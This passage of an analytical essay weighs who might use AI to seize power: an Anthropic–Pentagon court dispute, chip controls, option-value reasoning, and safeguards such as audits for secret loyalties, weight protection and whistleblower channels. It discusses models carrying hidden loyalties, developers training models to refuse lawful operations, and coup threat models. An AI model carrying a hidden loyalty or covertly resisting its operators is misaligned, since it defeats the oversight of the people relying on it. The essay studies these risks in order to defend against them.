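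Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found it undisputed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also noted that the department kept negotiating after applying the label, with Michael writing "we are very close here", and that agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos. She thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

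The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one, calling the department's decision reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) had criticised Lin's decision on similar grounds, arguing that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

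At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had also stressed that Claude was unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them calling it "a fundamental black box". That seems a weak reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of this kind. The government's stronger argument is that a supplier that objects to some uses could train its next model to refuse them.

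On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar panel decisions that favoured the executive.

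### How strong a check was it?

Anthropic's limits kept the department from getting the company's agreement to unrestricted use, but they may not have stopped the department from doing anything. The limits existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used Claude. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Fortune reported that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply a new internal military network.

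Company limits are generally weaker when officials can turn to other suppliers. Suppose four companies could each provide what an official wants for an illegitimate purpose, and each has an independent 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is only 24%. With just one private developer, it would be 70%. Having more developers therefore makes it easier for an official to find a willing supplier, though it also makes it harder for a company to seize power itself. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would remove this weakness, as long as officials obeyed it.

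Punishment can also make companies less likely to refuse. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In its request for a rehearing, the company argued that the decision puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic is arguing its own case, but other chief executives have plausibly noticed the risk too.

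A company could strengthen its limits by training its models to refuse, which would work even if the company couldn't see what the government was doing. But this would also make the appeals court's fear much more realistic, because a model might refuse in the middle of a legitimate operation. Limits that restrain officials more effectively also give the company more power over them. Someone who fears both officials and companies should want a legislature to set the limits and people outside the company to be able to inspect how it trains models to follow them.

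Nationalization would remove this check. Government engineers could still object or resign, but the government would no longer need an independent company's agreement. For someone who mainly fears that the head of government will seize power, the dispute is a reason to oppose nationalization, even if they think Anthropic was wrong about surveillance and weapons.

### Authoritarian states and the race against them

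Amodei ranks the dangers differently from people who worry most about domestic coups. Writing for Anthropic in July, he said his "primary concern" was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the US does. He fears this could give them permanent military superiority or let them repress their own people far more deeply. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry.

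If Amodei is right, several domestic policies would do little about the main danger. American auditors can't inspect a secret Chinese model, and nationalizing American companies wouldn't by itself take any chips away from China. Export controls would address the danger directly. He argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the US unless it gets American chips, and he wants a crackdown on smuggling to make the controls work.

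Anthropic benefits when Chinese competitors have fewer chips, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it. Amodei said in his February statement that the company had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that Amodei is asking the wrong question. Autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, but other countries should care whether it is aggressive abroad. The essay also criticizes him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another and both arm. It recommends international cooperation instead.

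The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove Amodei's concern. A government that never attacked anyone could still use AI to make its rule over hundreds of millions of people permanent, and a state that is peaceful now might become aggressive once it had overwhelming military superiority. The security dilemma is harder to answer, because chip controls could make China more determined to race or more willing to use force. In that case, the controls might cut the foreign risk by much less than 40%, or even raise it.

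Another objection is that racing authoritarian states can justify concentrating power at home. In 80,000 Hours' story about Apex AI, fear of China leads the US government to create the council. When the president later proposes blocking a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power for American AI, the council warns that China will overtake the US, and the president drops the proposal.

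The Anthropic case is a mild example of how a threat from abroad can make judges more reluctant to restrain officials. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. The Clearinghouse reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the department obtained vital AI during a war. The ruling was temporary and concerned an actual conflict, so it doesn't show that competition with China has the same effect.

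Amodei doesn't think the foreign danger excuses everything. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of his January essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder adds that his main worry about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button". His refusal in February fits that position.

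One can therefore support chip controls and oppose nationalization, even though people defend both by pointing to China. On the invented figures, chip controls reduce the total risk if the foreign risk is more than a quarter of the two domestic risks combined. If the controls also made people accept weaker checks at home, raising the domestic risks by 30% instead of 10%, the foreign risk would have to be more than three quarters of the domestic total. How a government justifies the controls, and what else it does in their name, could matter as much as how many chips they stop.

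The June directive used export controls differently, applying them to finished models and to foreigners everywhere, including those in allied countries. That may keep a dangerous model from an adversary, but it also gives the White House a way to reward or punish companies and other governments. The Stimson Center warns that countries afraid of losing access may turn to Chinese AI, which would weaken the case for such controls even among people who mainly fear China.

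### How could anyone tell which danger is greater?

People who plan to seize power seldom announce it, so evidence about intentions will usually be poor. It is easier to find out what each actor would still need from others. In the US today, a company's leaders would need the government not to intervene, but the events of June suggest that it would intervene. A head of government would need AI systems that follow illegal orders, and enough of them in the army and police to replace people who refuse. A foreign state would need more computing power or stolen models, and a way to turn better AI into power over other countries.

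This comparison suggests that American officials are currently more dangerous than American company leaders. History supports this, since elected leaders have sometimes dismantled the checks on their power, while companies have hardly ever taken over a modern state. But most of this evidence comes from before AI could do much of a government's work, and which group is more dangerous could change quickly.

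If the danger from companies were growing, we would see the government become unable to do without them. Warning signs would include officials relying on a company's AI to check that company's conduct, or a company using much stronger models internally than any outsider could test. If a company defied an order like the one in June and the government backed down, that would be much stronger evidence. Researchers could look for the earlier signs now by asking agencies whether they could replace their main AI supplier within a month.

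For officials, the outcome of Anthropic's case matters less than how the government behaves afterwards. If the company wins and the administration complies, that is evidence that courts can still restrain the executive over AI. If the administration instead finds another way to punish the company, the danger is greater than the ruling would suggest. It would also help to know whether other suppliers' contracts contain enforceable limits, and whether the armed forces train their systems to refuse illegal orders from the top.

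For a foreign state, the useful evidence is how far its best military systems lag behind and how it uses the advantages it already has. Public models give only a partial picture if Amodei is right that the most dangerous model could be secret. Estimates of smuggled chips and domestic chip production would help show whether chip controls are working. Evidence about aggression would have to come from how the state treats its neighbours, since a large surveillance system at home doesn't show whether the state plans to attack anyone.

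Who is likeliest to seize power will differ by country. Where a ruling party can already direct companies and courts, a company's usage limits would do little to restrain officials, and nationalization would change less than it would in the US. People there have most to fear from their own government, whatever its foreign policy. In a democracy with weak courts and a dominant AI company, the company might be a greater danger than the government.

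Most countries have no frontier developer. The companies and the government that could cut off their AI are foreign, and that government may be a friendly democracy, as it was for US allies in June. These countries have good reason to want open weights or their own data centres, even if an American who agreed with them about every probability would vote against both.

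## When is it better to act before the question is answered?

A country that relies on foreign AI has to act before it knows whether its supplier would ever cut it off, because data centres take a long time to build. Even when an answer could change a decision, it makes no sense to wait if the answer can't arrive in time, isn't worth the money and effort needed to get it, or would be ignored by the decision-maker.

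### What waiting costs

In the earlier example, the government put the chance that courts, legislators and auditors could restrain a centralized project at 30%, and knowing the answer was worth 2.4 points. That figure assumed a certain, free and immediate answer. Suppose instead that a year of research has a probability q of producing the answer, and that postponing the decision for the year adds d points of harm. Waiting pays only if:

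> 2.4 × q > d

If the research has an even chance of succeeding, it is worth 1.2 points. When AI is advancing slowly, the main harm from delay might be that companies don't know which rules to plan for. If that harm is 0.5 points, the government should wait. But suppose companies may automate AI research within the year, and regulators are holding back safeguards until they know how many developers there will be. Delay might then do 2 points of harm, and the government should choose many developers now. If delay did more than 2.4 points of harm, even research that was certain to succeed wouldn't justify waiting.

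In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), the economist Ben Bernanke found the same rule for investments that a firm can't undo. The firm should go ahead only when deferring the project would cost more than the information it expects to gain by waiting is worth.

For some questions, such as how China would respond to an American merger, q is close to zero however much anyone spends. For others, q depends on a deadline nobody knows. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, but that people can still plan sensibly. If a two-year study has an even chance of finishing before the government has to decide, its value is halved. A quicker study might finish in time, but it would also have to be accurate enough. The expert review in the earlier example was worth nothing unless it was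 right more than about 78% of the time.

Officials may also ignore the answer. If they would act on a favourable finding only one time in four, because they had already promised not to merge the companies, the answer would be worth 0.6 points instead of 2.4. If the research has an even chance of succeeding, that value falls to 0.3, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile even in the slow case. Researchers could easily check for this by asking officials beforehand what they would do after each answer. If the officials would do the same thing either way, the study might still be useful to a court or the next government.

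Often nobody has to wait for the answer. A government can keep many developers while the research goes on and merge them later if the findings support it, but it may not be able to undo an early merger if they don't.

### Choices that are hard to undo

Economists studying the environment worked out how irreversibility affects such decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, reduce the net benefits of an activity and justify restricting it. Claude Henry developed a similar idea that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

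Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. The owner of a piece of land chooses whether to develop it now, and if not, whether to develop it later. Development is permanent, and the owner will learn before the later choice how valuable the land is in its natural state. Leaving the land alone therefore has an extra benefit, called option value:

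> Option value = E[max over actions of later benefit] − max over actions of E[later benefit]

In the first term, the owner chooses after learning the answer, and in the second, the owner chooses beforehand. The formula resembles the one for the value of information, but the owner gets this benefit only by not developing the land in the first period. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision.

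The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example about a forest. Preserving the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out what the forest contains and then choosing is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. If clearing the forest immediately were worth 200, the owner would do better to wait, even though an ordinary comparison with permanent preservation would favour clearing it.

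Option value is sometimes too small to matter much. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests that found option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a small survey about a polluted lake in Iowa, by contrast, the value people placed on the chance to learn more came to over 75% of what they would otherwise have paid for cleaner water.

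Publishing a model's weights, like clearing the forest, can't be undone. In the earlier figures, keeping a model closed left 25 points of harm. Publishing its weights left 24 if a few copies were enough to check the leader, and 27 if an effective check took huge numbers of chips. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that a few copies would be enough. Publishing now leaves an average of 24.9 points, slightly less than keeping the model closed for good. But if the developer could learn the answer first, and publish only if a few copies were enough, the average would fall to 24.3. The developer should therefore hold back the weights until it learns the answer, unless waiting would add more than 0.6 points of harm.

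Scott Alexander proposes waiting for a first misuse before restricting open weights. This differs from the kind of waiting discussed here because developers would keep publishing weights in the meantime, so a government that does nothing isn't necessarily keeping its options open.

A merger might be nearly as hard to undo. The project would hold the staff, chips and trade secrets of several companies, and its leaders might have both the motive and the AI to resist a split. Suppose a government is 65% confident that the checks on a merged project would hold, just above the 60% break-even point. Merging immediately is then 1 point better on average than keeping many developers. But if a year's research has an even chance of settling the question, waiting gives the government a 50% chance of avoiding a 35% risk of losing 12 points. That is an average gain of 2.1 points over merging immediately,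 before subtracting any losses from the delay.

The government could make waiting less important by making the merger easier to reverse, for example by keeping the original teams separate or requiring a vote every two years to renew the project. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree.

### When keeping a choice open is costly

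The same post warns that delay often makes an action gradually less useful and sometimes makes it too late to work. Releasing a model's weights does much less to check power if the developer waits until the leader has far better models. A merger could become impossible if one company gained so large a lead during the year of research that the government could no longer absorb or restrain it. Suppose this has a 25% chance of happening, would add 10 points of harm, and would be prevented by merging immediately. Waiting then adds 2.5 points of expected harm, which is more than its 2.1-point benefit.

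The OECD describes a similar problem with climate change. Money spent on reducing emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming may be irreversible too, so postponing action can also close options. People who appeal to option value in debates about AI need to say which options each choice would close. Having many developers has the advantage that they can usually merge later, but only while none is powerful enough to refuse.

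Waiting also achieves nothing if only the irreversible step would reveal the answer. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the usual case for delay can fail in that situation. Releasing open weights may be similar in some ways, since testers can't anticipate everything that thousands of strangers will do with a model. Developers could learn something at less risk by publishing a weaker model first. Some of Hanemann's conclusions also need modification when people can develop land partially, so results for all-or-nothing choices may not fully apply to staged releases.

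### Leaving questions to later researchers

Research could also become much easier if we wait. Researchers at Forethought argue that AI will eventually add so much capacity for thinking about AI strategy that most of what people could contribute today will hardly matter, unless it informs a decision that must be made before then or improves the later research. So they want people to concentrate on the period before this capacity reaches 100 times its present level, plus a month or two for the extra research to produce results. They guess this period might last about five years, but it could be as short as a year and a half or as long as fifteen years.

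Several questions about concentrated power fall within that period: whether the AI industry will shrink to a few companies, how serious the danger of a coup is before AI becomes much stronger, and which of society's checks will stop working once AI does much of the work, and how people can repair them beforehand. But the researchers would postpone designing legal systems for superintelligent agents or deciding how to divide up galaxies. They also see relatively little reason to work directly now on coups that would require much stronger AI, though they think building coalitions against such coups may be useful. They still suggest a quick first look at the postponed questions, in case they have misjudged the timing.

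This advice is in tension with Forethought's warning, in its coup report, that safeguards must be ready by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup and that preparation has to start today. The two positions are compatible if most of the early work consists of adopting rules and winning support for them, but not if the safeguards need years of research, as reliable methods for detecting secret loyalties might.

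Ord objected that nobody can be sure the later help will arrive. Let V be the value of working on a question today if no extra help comes, and p the chance that others do more than 100 times as much work on it before anyone needs the answer. If they do, today's work keeps less than a hundredth of its value:

> Expected value of working on it now ≈ (1 − p) × V + p × (at most 0.01 × V)

The value roughly halves when p is 50% and falls about tenfold when p is 90%. Halving a topic's value often won't change which one a researcher should choose, because the best topic in one category can easily be more than twice as valuable as the best in another. Ord concludes that timing should be one factor in choosing research topics but shouldn't automatically rule any out.

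Ord also considers how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumes that the value of a little more work on a topic is inversely proportional to the amount of work already done on it. Two equally important topics should then receive effort in proportion to the chance that today's work will still be needed. A topic with a 50% chance of receiving overwhelming help later should get half as much work as one with no such chance, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a quick first look. He acknowledges that the result may depend on his assumption that the help will be either overwhelming or negligible.

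In reply, one of the researchers accepted the arithmetic but disputed how to use it, arguing that someone working on a postponed question should plan specifically for a world in which the help never comes, and ask how much influence today's work would have there. Such worlds look worse, but it isn't clear whether people today have more or less influence over them. People might also be able to make the help more likely to arrive. The researcher also thought that p could exceed 90% for many questions. For example, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

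Ord agreed about planning for such worlds, though he wasn't sure how much difference it made. He still thought few questions would reach 90%. AI might become good at engineering long before it was good at conceptual work, people might need the answer early so that others had time to accept it, and researchers outside the leading companies might not have access to the best systems.

His point about access is especially important for research on concentrated power. If a company's leaders kept the strongest AI to themselves, independent researchers would lack its help just when they needed to work out how to restrain those leaders. AI advisers that subtly favoured their developer would also be a poor source of answers. Postponing research on how outsiders can check a developer is therefore riskier than postponing research on, say, how to tax robots in 2045. Some preparations, such as building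 a coalition or training judges, would also take time even with good AI advice.

### When an answer does harm

Publicity about how a small group might take power could give ambitious people ideas. It could also start the scramble that 80,000 Hours fears, even among people with no wish to rule, if they believed others were about to try.

An accurate report on possible coups can make a coup more likely, as a simple game shows. Two leaders each decide whether to seize power or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10. A leader who seizes power alone gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both try, each gets 3. Holding back is the better choice for a leader who is more than 60% confident that the other will do the same. Suppose both start out 70% confident, and a well-publicized report lowers their confidence to 50%. Both will now try to seize power, although each would have preferred that neither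 did.

News about a rival's abilities can have a similar effect, as it did in the two-team race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But secrecy is dangerous too, since rivals may assume the worst about each other and plotters benefit when nobody is watching. Developers could reveal some things and not others. For example, an inspector could confirm that a company had paused training without disclosing how good its models were.

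Whether to publish a finding depends on how it affects both attempts to seize power and defences against them. A report that helps defenders stop a quarter of the plots that would otherwise succeed still does more harm than good if it makes such plots more than a third more common. Researchers will rarely know these numbers, but they can choose topics and audiences that favour defenders. 80,000 Hours points out that work on audits or transparency is harder to misuse than detailed accounts of how to seize power. It also suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Researchers could share the most sensitive findings only with auditors and legislators from several parties.

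### Measures that don't depend on the answer

Governments and companies don't need to wait for research before adopting a measure that looks good under every plausible answer to the open questions. Four candidates are audits for secret loyalties, protection of model weights, shared access for several branches of government, and whistleblower protection. 80,000 Hours and Forethought recommend all four in some form, but nobody has tested them against a real attempt to seize power with AI.

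Audits can help no matter who tampers with a model or how many developers there are. Forethought wants auditors to examine the model, the training data, the code and the history of changes to the code. Audits might matter most in a centralized project, but they would also be least reliable there, because outsiders would be furthest behind and any AI systems the project used for the audit might share the model's hidden loyalty.

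A weak audit could do harm by making people overconfident. Suppose 5% of the systems offered to an army have a hidden loyalty, and the audit catches 60% of those with no false alarms. About 2% of the systems that pass are still disloyal. If the clean results persuaded the army to deploy more than about 2.4 times as many systems, it would end up with more disloyal ones than it would have without the audit. So audits are robust only if armies don't treat a pass as proof of safety, and if they limit how much damage any one supplier's systems could do.

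Protecting weights means preventing both tampering and copying. Preventing tampering is worthwhile under almost any answer to the open question, since hardly anyone benefits from letting one person secretly alter a model. Forethought recommends dividing development among separate teams, having several people review the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint lets people detect later changes, but not a loyalty that someone added during training. Forethought considers senior executives the greatest threat, and a system that gives the chief executive a master key would not stop the chief executive from tampering.

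Preventing copying is more complicated because it also preserves the leader's exclusive access. If the leader is the main danger, tighter secrecy could increase that danger unless the developer also shares access with independent bodies. Someone who wants the weights published will also value secrecy less, but may still want to prevent theft until testing is complete.

Forethought would share access differently depending on the ability. It would typically share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee military AI without distributing it widely. The risk of theft still grows with each body that has access. If each of three bodies had an independent 5% chance of leaking a dangerous ability, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14%.

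The bodies also have to be independent in practice. Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of resisting an abuse. If they all decide separately, the chance that at least one resists is 87.5%. If the president controls two of them and they always act together, the chance is 75%. When one party controls both the presidency and the legislature, access for "several branches" may add little unless it includes courts and opposition members. Such access could also do harm if it gave officials new surveillance tools while everyone assumed the other branches were checking how they used them.

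Whistleblower protection is a failsafe for when other forms of transparency don't work. It requires secure ways to report wrongdoing and protection from retaliation. It helps little if a plot needs no human staff. If each employee who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports is 92% with 50 such employees but only 23% with five. Protection that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise the chance with five employees to 41%.

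Protecting whistleblowers could also backfire if a director responded by replacing employees with AI sooner. Going from 50 unprotected employees to five protected ones would cut the chance of a report from 92% to 41%. Forethought's proposal to keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development would help prevent this. Forethought also suggests training AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup, but a mistaken system could accuse innocent people or disclose secrets. Reports from people or AI need to go to more than one institution, in case the plotters control one of them.

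Each of these measures can be done badly, but each has a version that seems worth adopting before deciding whether there should be one project or many. They also cost money and slow down work, and a powerful leader could remove some of them. Forethought acknowledges this risk but notes that no company or official could unilaterally remove government oversight, or contract terms enforced by technical controls. It thinks other measures will last longer if they reduce productivity only slightly and people understand the reasons for them.

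Another reason to adopt safeguards early is that companies may agree to them only while they don't know who will lead. Suppose two companies are equally likely to end up with a lasting lead, and a binding agreement on safeguards would leave the eventual leader 3 units worse off and the other company 5 units better off. Before they know who will lead, each expects to gain 1 unit on average, so both should sign. Once they know, the leader should refuse.
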